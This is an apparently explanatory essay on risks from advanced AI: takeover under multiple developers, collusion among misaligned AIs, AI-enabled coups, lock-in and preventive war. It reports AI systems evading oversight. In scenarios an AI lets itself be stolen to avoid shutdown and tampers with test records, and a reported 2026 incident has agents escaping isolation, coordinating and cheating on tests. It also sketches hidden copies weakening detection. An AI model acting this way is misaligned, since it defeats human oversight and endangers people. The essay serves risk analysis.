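Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of building a misaligned system that is capable of taking over. If there are no other developers, the risk of takeover is 20%. Now suppose there are five developers, each with an independent 20% chance of failure. If one misaligned system is enough for a takeover, as in the urn argument, people are safe only if all five developers succeed. The chance of that is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the risk is 67%. If instead an aligned system can always stop a misaligned one, a takeover happens only when all five developers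 fail, and the risk is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

If the developers all make the same mistakes, so that either every system is misaligned or none is, the risk is 20% with five developers, the same as with one.

Racing may also raise each developer's chance of failure. With five developers, the risk of takeover changes as follows:

| What a takeover requires | 20% chance of failure each | 30% each | 40% each |
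|---|---|---|---|
| One misaligned system | 67% | 83% | 92% |
| At least three misaligned systems | 6% | 16% | 32% |
| All five misaligned | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1% |
| All fail or succeed together | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Compare a single developer that has a 20% chance of failure with a group of five developers. If one failure is fatal, each of the five would need a chance of failure of about 4% for the group to be as safe as the single developer. If all five must fail, racing makes the group more dangerous than the single developer only when it pushes each one's chance above 72%. If three failures are enough, the threshold is about a third, which a hard race might plausibly reach.

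### When one failure is enough

Four aligned AI systems might be little help against one misaligned system if it can launch an attack that is almost impossible to undo. To stop an engineered pandemic, for example, defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and get it to billions of people, while the attacker has to succeed only once. A takeover that requires control of armies, factories and power grids would be slower, and aligned systems already working for governments and companies would have more chances to block it.

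Extra developers improve safety only if aligned systems often contain misaligned ones. Suppose nobody could contain a single developer's misaligned AI, while five developers could contain each other's with some fixed probability. If each developer has a 20% chance of building a misaligned AI, five are safer than one only if containment works at least 78% of the time. If racing raises that chance to 30% for each of the five, containment has to work 85% of the time. And if governments could contain a lone developer's AI just as reliably, the single developer would be safer.

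The time between developers also matters. If the first powerful AI has no rivals for long enough, the outcome depends mostly on whether that AI is aligned. A misaligned one takes over before the others are ready, while an aligned one has time to prepare defences against later threats. The risk would then be about 20% with five developers, just as with one. The lead it needs depends on how quickly an AI can attack, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality.

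### Shared flaws

Different developers' alignment failures are unlikely to be independent. Cotra expects AI systems in different countries to go through broadly similar training, which could give all of them an incentive to undermine human control. A developer that trains its model on a leading model's answers may also copy that model's flaws, and one that steals the leading model's weights gets the same model.

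Experiments on current models show that competing companies' systems make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

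Models also tend to favour the work of other models. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues found that language models choosing between consumer products, academic papers and films consistently preferred those described by an AI to those described by a person. This may be because they prefer a familiar style, and neither experiment shows that models share hidden aims. But an AI that checks another company's AI may overlook mistakes that both make and judge its work too generously.

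If disaster requires every developer to fail, even a modest chance of a shared flaw removes most of the protection that comes from having several developers. Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of building a misaligned system. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.03%, and the chance that at least one fails is 67%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all their training methods contain the same flaw, which misaligns every system, and that they otherwise fail independently, with each developer's total risk still at 20%. The chance that all five fail rises to 10%, while the chance that at least one fails drops to 50%, because more of the failures happen together.

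Davidson suggested that a successful project might share a reliable alignment method with other developers. Doing so would make every developer less likely to fail, but their remaining failures would be more alike.

### Would AI systems from different companies cooperate against people?

If misaligned systems tended to work against each other, people could use some to catch the rest. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people can arrange even superintelligent question-answering systems so that they don't collude. If several different systems propose answers and others look for errors and deception, a conspiracy would need all of them to take part, because one honest critic could expose it. The designers can also limit what the systems tell each other, train them for opposing roles, and use fixed models that remember nothing from one question to the next.

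Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, and that it is therefore wrong to dismiss the whole approach because others fail. The case doesn't depend on having several companies. One developer could build such a panel, while systems from competing companies might meet few of the conditions:

| What makes collusion harder | A panel that one organisation designs | Several companies' agents working in the economy |
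|---|---|---|
| One honest system can expose the plot | Yes, if every answer goes to several critics | Only if it sees the evidence and people believe it |
| Different training and aims | Yes, if the designers choose varied systems | Partly, because companies use similar data and methods |
| Little communication | Yes | No, because the agents share the internet |
| No memory of earlier dealings | Yes | Usually not, because customers want agents that remember |

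Yudkowsky argued that people couldn't rely on systems much smarter than themselves to betray each other. If 20 superintelligences would all do better by cooperating, they would look for a way to do it, including ways their designers hadn't thought of. They wouldn't need similar goals, since almost any two systems whose goals aren't exact opposites can both gain from a deal. In his view, they could also predict each other well enough to trust one another, while people couldn't predict them. If people did understand an AI that well, they could build one they trusted and wouldn't need the other 19.

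Suppose an AI values controlling everything at 100 and controlling half at 50, and thinks an alliance with one other AI would have a 60% chance of defeating humanity. If failure is worth nothing to it, joining is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30. To get it to report the plot instead, people would have to offer it something it values at more than 30 and convince it that they would keep their promise. If 20 AIs shared control equally and the odds stayed the same, each share would be worth 5 and joining would be worth 3, so a modest offer might be enough. But people can't make an offer in time if they don't know that a plot exists.

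*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AI systems with conflicting goals could still ally against people because they could negotiate far faster with each other than with us. Similarly, two colonial powers may hate each other more than they dislike a local tribe, yet still divide the tribe's land between them, because their diplomats meet constantly and rarely meet with the tribe. The AI systems might agree to build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals, and people who hadn't solved alignment would have no way to check that it served them too.

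One commenter replied that some AI systems would probably be partly aligned, and that their shared concern for people would give them a basis for an alliance. Misaligned systems would have less in common, so their coalition might be weaker. The commenter compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War, although another participant in the debate pointed out that the Soviet Union was responsible for much of the Allied victory. The argument also works only if the partly aligned systems are strong enough to affect the outcome, which is less likely if every developer has the same flaw.

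Yudkowsky accepted that weaker AGI systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what people could do with them that would stop stronger systems six months later. Drexler answered that the weaker systems could design and test defences, which people would build before the stronger systems arrived. Another researcher agreed with Drexler about large, carefully designed groups, but thought two unconstrained superintelligences would almost certainly collude.

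In the race ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of an intelligence explosion, the misaligned AI systems of the United States and China cooperate to disempower both governments. *AI 2027 Response* calls the deal implausible because one system is much stronger than the other and negotiating would be difficult. A much stronger AI may prefer to fight, but it could also offer the weaker one a small share in return for help against people.

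The AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), begins with three American companies within a month of each other in AI development. The leading company's AI is misaligned. It expects its developer to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy, which then allies itself with China's own misaligned AI. A competing American company has built an aligned AI, and the government asks the two American systems to test each other. The aligned AI detects the misalignment, but the misaligned one has tampered with its records, so the results look ambiguous to human experts.

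In the end the two misaligned AIs threaten war and settle for three-quarters of space, while people keep Earth and the remaining quarter. The misaligned AIs get more than their strength would justify because the aligned AI wants to avoid human deaths. An AI that cares about people may be easier to blackmail than one that doesn't, so equally capable aligned AIs might not always contain misaligned ones.

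The scenario's author thinks that having more companies makes both aligned and misaligned AGI more likely to appear, and is unsure which would win. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, found the story a bit too fast and too optimistic. A scenario like this can show that an alliance is coherent, but not how likely one is.

### Many copies of one model

An incident in July 2026 provides some real evidence about copies of the same model. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026), which evaluates AI, investigated with Redwood Research and found that roughly 1,200 agents were communicating with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

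About 700 agents joined the Hugging Face attack, according to Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), written after Cotra took part in the investigation. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a single unreleased research model and notes that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. One agent's bad goal could therefore spread to agents that had begun with ordinary tasks.

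Running more copies did not provide more independent checks. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer, reports that METR found no evidence that any of the 1,200 agents tried to warn people, although three considered it. If each agent had had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so would have been about 1 in 170,000. The agents evidently shared whatever kept them quiet. For estimating risk, 1,200 copies of one model are therefore closer to one system than to 1,200 independent systems.

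The agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to take over, and they sometimes disrupted each other's work. A few were instances of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cooperation wasn't limited to exact copies. Because every agent came from the same company, though, the incident doesn't show whether models from competing companies would cooperate.

### Partial and total failure

OpenAI recovered from the incident, isolating the model responsible and tightening its security. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) links the August training pause to the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity. Outside organisations can notice a failure that a developer has missed, though a victim need not be an AI developer to do this.

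Cotra is less reassured. She says the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The next step would be for agents to keep a hidden group of copies running inside a company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them, until they controlled the company's AI development. Cotra expects that within about six months frontier agents will be capable of keeping such a group running, and she thinks people may not get another warning this clear.

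If such a group captured the only frontier developer, people would have to shut down the best AI they had, with no replacement of similar quality. Hospitals, banks and armies that relied on it would have a strong reason to keep it running. With several developers, customers could switch. In the AI Futures scenario, the American government can shut down the leading AI, which is misaligned, partly because another company has an aligned system nearly as good.

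The same scenario also shows a disadvantage of having many states. The misaligned AI publishes its own weights, and over a dozen countries without a comparable AI start using it because they fear American dominance more than they fear the AI. A single world authority could order a shutdown everywhere, but in a divided world a misaligned system can look for a government willing to protect it.

Competition may also expose smaller failures to outsiders earlier, because companies that need revenue release their systems sooner. In the scenario, a coding error by a commercial AI kills four hospital patients, and the public reaction leads to more spending on safety. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a whole industry will probably test AI more thoroughly than one organisation could, so a deceptive system could fool a single organisation more easily. The essay also lists dangers of having many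 developers, including the spread of weapons technology and a continuing risk that some AI will attempt a takeover.

People would have to contain every serious failure, because each new one is another chance for an AI to escape control. Early failures make later systems safer only if developers correct the cause before the next system arrives, and competitors a few months apart have little time to do so. Even perfect containment would leave the risk of gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require a misaligned AI.

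## The case that one actor in control would be catastrophic

The main argument against a single controlling actor is the danger of a power grab, which remains even if developers solve misalignment. Every ruler so far has needed the help of many people, but a ruler with obedient AI could do without them.

### Why rulers have needed other people

A ruler can't patrol a capital, collect taxes or run power stations alone, so soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall and workers can strike. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, interior minister and KGB chief tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They sent tanks into Moscow, but elite units refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

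Political scientists often treat coups as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what others are likely to do. Officers want to end up on the winning side, so a plotter has to convince many of them that the others will join before anyone reports the plot. Democracies depend on this difficulty too. Their veto points and professional norms work because a would-be dictator needs many people to break the rules together. *Extreme power concentration*, a forum post by a member of the research group EuroSafeAI, argues that AI could remove this obstacle.

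Suppose a plot needs 50 officers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to 77%. If one person can give the orders directly to the AI, the plot needs no other person's cooperation.

Thousands of soldiers used to decide separately whether to refuse an order. An AI could also refuse, but copies of one model tend to behave alike, so whoever trains the model decides in advance whether all of them would put the law first or obey.

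Companies that supply AI can also refuse to cooperate. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over limits on military use of the company's models a warning shot. But a company's refusal is a weaker check than an army's, because a government with only one supplier has a strong reason to take it over, and a government with several can switch to a more compliant one.

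### Three ways to seize power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. They think this could happen in established democracies as well as in weak states.

A head of state or military commander could replace human personnel with AI systems loyal to that leader. This could happen gradually and legally, since each replacement might save money or match what a rival army was doing. Even an AI built to follow the chain of command would be dangerous, because the chain ends with one person. By the time that person gave an illegal order, few people would be left who could disobey it.

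The leaders of an AI project could instead build hidden loyalties into systems that other people use. Military robots, for instance, might pass every security test and later carry out a coup for the developer. In Cotra's example, the chief executive uses AI this way once government agencies depend on the company's models. If AI systems develop their own successors, they could pass the loyalty on, so the plotters might need to tamper with a model only once.

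Whether buying from several suppliers protects against hidden loyalties depends on how large a share of the forces a coup requires. Suppose an army buys equally from three suppliers, each with an independent 10% chance of having a hidden loyalty. There is a 27% chance that at least one has one and a 3% chance that two or more do. Three suppliers are therefore safer than one if a coup needs most of the army, but more dangerous if a third is enough. Small forces have often carried out successful coups because the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

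The remaining method would be for senior people in an AI project or a government to keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy, hack opponents and persuade the public. The number of developers matters most for this method because, as Cotra argues, courts and opposition parties can defend themselves only while rivals sell systems that are nearly as good. A single buyer with most of the world's compute could also remove that defence, since power depends on how many copies of a system the buyer can run.

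### Why such rule could last

Bostrom lists several outside pressures on a badly run country today. Other states may overtake it or intervene in it, its people may emigrate, and foreign technology may reach it. Better-run societies also show its people what reform could achieve. A bad singleton, meaning a single actor in control of the world, would face none of these pressures.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, ask whether such a regime could last for millions of years. They begin with why past governments fell. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, seeing the wealth of freer countries made Soviet party members lose faith in their own system. Neither could happen to a government that ruled the whole world, because there would be no other countries.

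Rulers also die, and their successors may have other ideas. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems don't age and can be copied to many places, so a regime could entrust its aims to them. But succession may matter less than it seems. The researcher Anders Sandberg found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, presumably because most lose power in other ways first.

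A regime whose soldiers and officials were loyal AI systems would be safe from rebellion, because it would have no disloyal insiders and the rest of the population would be too weak to overthrow it. New technology could still upset the balance between groups, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism to spread. But Finnveden and colleagues doubt that any invention would help a powerless group enough for it to defeat one that already controlled nearly everything.

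A regime would also have to stop its own aims from changing. Copying solves part of this problem. If each copy of a record has a 1% chance of damage, and a computer reads three copies and accepts the majority version, the chance of an error is about 0.03%. With five copies it is about 0.001%. This works only when the copies fail independently, so it wouldn't help if AI systems learned something new about the world that changed all their values in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues suggest running an unchanged copy of the original system for important decisions or, in the extreme case, forbidding philosophy and technological progress.

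Having AI watch everyone is expensive but may become cheaper. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year. At that price, one full-time AI observer for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times world output. In past decades, the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 every ten years. A decade at the fastest rate would cut the bill to $2.3 trillion, about 2% of world output, but a decade at the slowest rate would leave it above 2022 world output. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime could probably manage with far less surveillance, since it might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

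A ruler doesn't need any of this on the first day, because the regime could make itself safe for a few decades and use that time to make itself safe for centuries. If AI greatly speeds up technology and politics, a ruler could face many wars and upheavals within one lifetime, so even someone who only wanted to stay in power until old age might have to build institutions that could last much longer.

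Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. They are most confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, since it could simply stop changing. They think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for trillions of years, unless it meets aliens. The least certain step is whether people could give AI systems the right aims and keep those aims from drifting. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. But a tyranny that lasted only 200 years would still be a disaster, and showing that risk requires much less than the full argument.

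### An estimate of the risk

Researchers disagree about who would be most likely to gain such power, and how. In *New 80k problem profile*, an introduction to her work for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar notes that some expect deliberate seizures of power, while others expect economic forces to concentrate it. She adds that some worry about company heads and others about heads of state.

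*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post written under the pseudonym nonplus that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what those in control intend.

The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve a head of government make up more than half of the total. Routes that involve the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total, though it is unclear from the wording whether this includes the partnership with a head of government. The figure is fairly low because a company has to get past its own government, though Cotra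 is less sure that the government would act in time.

These numbers are mostly judgement. nonplus gives wide ranges and explains that they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Comparable events have been too rare to check the numbers against. Dividing a risk into many routes can also push the total up, because people tend to judge a list of specific possibilities likelier than the same possibilities lumped together. The ranking of the routes is more informative than the 23%, because others can examine the reason behind it, which is that governments have armies and companies don't.

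### What the world could lose under a mild ruler

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that even if the people in control are neither cruel nor greedy, the future could go much worse than it might have, because a small group is unlikely to include anyone with unusually good values.

In its simplest model, the people who hold power divide up the resources of space. "Bodhisattvas" have the right values and want to fill the universe with flourishing beings. "Rivals" want just as much space for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves. "Easygoers", by far the most common group, want a pleasant life in this galaxy and don't care much about the rest. Because easygoers leave distant galaxies to anyone who wants them, a single bodhisattva could do an enormous amount of good. If B bodhisattvas and R rivals hold power, the world achieves B / (B + R) of its potential value.

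Assume that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A group of 25 then has only a 0.5% chance of including either, and the expected value is half of that. Forethought also adds "destroyers", who would ruin everything if they could. The table shows the expected share of the possible value, first without destroyers and then if one person in 100,000 is a destroyer:

| People holding power | No destroyers | One destroyer per 100,000 people |
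|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

Without destroyers, adding people to the group in power never lowers the expected value, although the gains stop once the group almost certainly includes a bodhisattva or a rival. With destroyers, the expected value in this example is highest when about 15,000 people share power. Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely that one person could do so much damage, and gives this danger less weight than the benefits of including more people.

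A larger group can also fund shared goods that each member values only a little. Suppose each person values a unit spent on a shared good m times as much as a unit spent on themselves. If N people each contribute one unit, each gives up 1 and receives m × N, so the deal is worth making only if N is at least 1/m. Twenty-five rulers would fund only goods that each of them valued at least 4% as much as private spending, while a million people could fund goods that each of them valued a millionth as much.

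Values may also improve through argument. A dictator with total control might hear only from flatterers, including AI systems built to please. Forethought expects most of the gain from disagreement to come from expanding the group in control from one person to between ten and 100, provided they talk to each other. Larger groups are more likely to include someone who takes an unpopular moral view seriously and finds an insight in it that the others would accept.

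Forethought estimates that the best number of people in power is between 10,000 and one million, if they differ as much as people chosen at random. Members of a group that seized power together would probably be much more alike, so 25 plotters might be only as diverse as a few people chosen at random. Forethought concludes that preventing coups by small groups is especially important compared with more diffuse problems such as rising wealth inequality.

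The result depends heavily on how rare good values are. Forethought's range for bodhisattvas runs from one person in four to one in a million. At one in four, a random group of 25 would almost certainly include one. The model also counts value in proportion to the resources people use well, so a happy Earth surrounded by empty galaxies scores almost nothing, though someone who cares mainly about the people alive today would consider it a good outcome. Forethought thinks, however, that giving less weight to quantity would probably strengthen the case for diversity. The model also leaves out the unfairness of extreme concentration and the likelihood that people who stage coups are worse than average, and Forethought expects both to favour a wider distribution of power.

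### Would several AI projects prevent a coup?

Having many AI companies in a country gives little protection if one person commands all the AI they sell to the state. A president could staff the army with systems from five competing companies, and if every system obeyed the president, competition between the companies would make no difference. The EuroSafeAI post argues more broadly that replacing human labour shifts power to whoever controls the machines, even in a multipolar world.

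The two largest routes in the estimate by nonplus also have opposite implications for whether the West should merge its AI projects. A head of government who wants a corporate partner would have an easier task if a merger left only one company that mattered. But if the main danger is that an autocracy overtakes the democracies, a merger might reduce it by increasing their lead.

If one of several powerful states has a coup, the others can't stop it, but they can keep the new regime from ruling the world. A coup in one state would give a small group control of humanity's future only if that state dominated the others, either already or later. If the leading state had a 20% chance of a coup and an independent 30% chance of becoming dominant, the chance of both would be 6%. The two might not be independent, since a regime that had seized power might try harder to dominate. And if several states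 each had a coup, the world could end up with a handful of dictators who agreed to leave each other alone.

### Could a singleton be good?

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep many different societies within it, which would restore some of the outside examples that a unified world lacks. A superintelligent singleton might also do nothing more than guarantee security, so discreetly that people hardly noticed. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist every change except those from approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. People in a world locked into free elections could still change their minds about almost everything else.

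*Singleton*, an older forum post on world government, sets a modest standard, under which a singleton would be acceptable if it were at least as good as any developed democracy today. Whether to support one therefore depends on how likely it would be to turn despotic. How it came about would greatly affect that risk. If the world's governments negotiated it, many people could object to its design from the start, whereas a coup would install rulers who had already ignored the rules and whom the public could not remove.

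Even in a democratic singleton, elections might not bind leaders. They do today partly because soldiers and officials would refuse to serve a leader who cancelled an election. If AI did their jobs, elections would bind leaders only if the AI were loyal to the constitution and nobody could secretly retrain it.

A singleton may be unavoidable in the long run. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, since people have organised in ever larger units, from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. Even if he is right, keeping power divided during the AI transition would be worthwhile if it gave people more time and more say in what kind of singleton they got.

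### Power grabs and AI takeover

The 23% estimate assumes that people solve alignment, so it can't be compared directly with the risk of AI takeover. If superintelligence arrives and the chance of solving alignment is p, the chance that a small group takes control is 0.23 × p. If every alignment failure led to an AI takeover, takeover would be the larger risk whenever p was below 81%. If only half of the failures did, the threshold would be about 68%. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, so they have reason to worry more about a small group taking control than about AI takeover. On their figures, the chance of extreme concentration would be about 21%. Someone who gave alignment a 50% chance would put that figure at under 12%, and might accept a single careful project if it made alignment failure much less likely.

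That trade assumes that concentrating power reduces the risk of AI takeover. One reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that a coup would increase that risk. Plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems in check. A misaligned AI could follow the plan until the last step and then keep the power for itself. The reader added that an AI handing power back would at least be evidence that alignment had worked.

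An AI takeover and a human power grab may also be hard to tell apart while they are happening. Hadshar reports the objection that most takeovers would involve both human and AI power-seeking, and that the world would lose most of the future's value either way. The remedies still differ, because better alignment makes an AI takeover less likely but helps prevent a human power grab only if developers also limit whose orders the AI will follow.

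## Stability and war between two or a few AI powers

If several states stay strong, a small group that seizes one of them can't easily rule the rest. But strong states can fight each other, and AI may give them new reasons to do so. Much of the danger comes from expected changes in strength, so two states that are equally strong today may still go to war if one of them is about to pull ahead.

### Why states fight when a bargain would suit both

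War is puzzling if leaders are rational, because it destroys part of what they are fighting over. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and a war would destroy 20. Fighting is then worth 40 to each on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why they may still fail to agree on one.

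One cause of war is private information. A state knows more about its own strength than its rival does, and often has reason to bluff or to hide what it knows. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence, but the Russians had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and Japan couldn't prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked. An online essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, points out that AI creates the same problem. A state can use satellites to count a rival's tanks and estimate the size of its data centres, but not to see which algorithms run inside them.

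The other reason is a commitment problem. A state that is getting stronger can't bind itself to keep a bargain later, so a declining state may attack even when nobody is bluffing. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. Even if Russia never attacked, it could have pushed harder in the Balkans and destabilised Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war but wasn't enough to cause the war on its own.

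### When a rival is about to pull ahead

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war. His version of the condition is easy to apply to AI. Suppose China and the United States are level, and China expects the United States to pull ahead for good. Let p be the American chance of winning a war today, Δ the amount by which AI will raise that chance, and d the share of the disputed value that a war would destroy. If both states care enough about the future, China does better by attacking now when

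Δ × (1 − d) > d.

Suppose the United States has a 50% chance of winning a war now, AI will raise that chance to 80%, and a war would destroy 20 of the 100 at stake. If China attacks now, it can expect half of the remaining 80, or 40. If China waits, the United States could expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 from a war, so it will accept no less than 64 in peace, which leaves China 36. China therefore attacks. Both states would have done better with a permanent even split, but the United States can't credibly promise to settle for 50 when it could soon get 64.

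The more a war destroys, the larger the expected shift has to be:

| Share of the value that war destroys | Rise in the rival's chance of winning that makes attacking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 5 points |
| 10% | More than 11 points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 30% | More than 43 points |
| 40% | More than 67 points |

An evenly matched rival can gain at most 50 points, so a war that destroys a third or more of the value is never worth fighting. A full nuclear war would destroy far more. A limited attack that destroys little and stops the rival's rise is more tempting.

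Fearon's original condition makes war more likely. If p₁ and p₂ are the rival's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ (between 0 and 1) is the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one, it attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

For a patient state, δ is close to 1, so the right-hand side is close to zero. Almost any decline is then enough, unless the war would cost more than the state could expect to win. The models differ because Fearon lets the rising state make the demands. If a war costs China 10, attacking now is worth 50 − 10 = 40. Waiting leaves it 20 − 10 = 10, because the United States can demand an extra 10 if China wants to avoid fighting. In Powell's model, the declining state makes the offers and keeps whatever the two states save by avoiding war.

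In both models, the states can avoid war if the rising one can give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. The equivalent in AI would be sharing models or chips.

First-strike advantages can also cause war. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. No peace can hold if attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. For example, if a state wins 70% of the time when it attacks and 40% when it defends, and war costs each side 10 points, the gain of 30 points exceeds the combined cost of 20. Fearon doubts that leaders reasoned this way even in 1914. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly narrow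 the range of bargains that both sides would keep.

AI could make the commitment problem unusually severe. States that break treaties today lose trade and allies, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore these penalties. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50% chance that a country that builds superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage.

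### Would AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Thirty years after his article on war, Fearon rejected much of this worry in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. He pointed to North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads and still can't make North Korea give up its weapons.

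A state facing a rival with far better AI could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks and use decoys. If missile defence became too good, it could hide small bombs inside the rival's territory. No AI could predict a line of attack that a general chose by tossing a coin in private. Fearon concludes that being first to AGI is unlikely to give a state a military advantage large enough to justify a preventive attack. He worries more that AI will help terrorists and other small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

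Fearon thinks nuclear weapons would help a state resist coercion on its vital interests, even by a much richer leading power. In the same collection, Karl Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a false belief that a rival is close to disarming them could still provoke an attack.

Kreps therefore sees the long, ambiguous period before AGI as the main danger, and suggests that faster, more open progress could be more stable. Miles Brundage disagrees because speed pushes companies and governments to cut corners. Powell's condition supports Kreps only if everyone could see the progress and keep up with it. If faster progress instead gives one side a large lead, preventive war becomes more attractive.

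### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a way to manage the danger. They argue that a state can't ignore a rival's bid for sole possession of superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system and would endanger everyone if it loses control. They therefore expect other states to threaten sabotage, and they call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

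A state might escalate its sabotage in steps, first spying on a rival's project and quietly corrupting its training runs, then launching open cyberattacks, and finally bombing data centres or power plants. Sabotage aims to make the rival's bid for dominance fail, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this sabotage to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They hope deterrence of this kind would hold for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint.

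In Powell's terms, sabotage can prevent a large shift in power while destroying little. Suppose staying level is worth 50 to China and falling behind is worth 36. If sabotage works half the time, it is worth 43 on average, so China gains 7 by trying. If sabotage also risks a nuclear war that China values at zero, China should still go ahead if the risk is below about 16%. If China instead values nuclear war at −400, far worse than losing everything, it should accept a risk of only about 1.6%. Whether China would carry out a threat of sabotage therefore depends heavily on how much it fears escalation.

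### What sabotage would require

A state has to know when its rival is getting close. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, doubts that this is possible. Developers themselves often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model may improve a great deal after its main training, so a foreign spy agency would struggle even more. Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). History gives these doubts some support. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* notes that two years passed between a defector revealing the Soviet biological weapons programme and foreign inspections.

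Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence explosion would probably take months or years, which leaves time to respond, and that the threat of sabotage would push states to allow inspections. MIRI considers the second argument circular, because the threat is supposed to bring about inspections, but a state would need inspections to know when to carry it out. A state could threaten something it can already see, such as a large data centre, but that threat would be broader and more dangerous.

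The rival also needs some idea of what it mustn't do. Hendrycks suggests a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is very late, and that a developer could approach it in small steps, none of which would obviously justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with vague limits. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would lead to a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit by bringing down its power grid. The comparison is imperfect, because research can be automated gradually, without a distinct event like an attack on a power grid.

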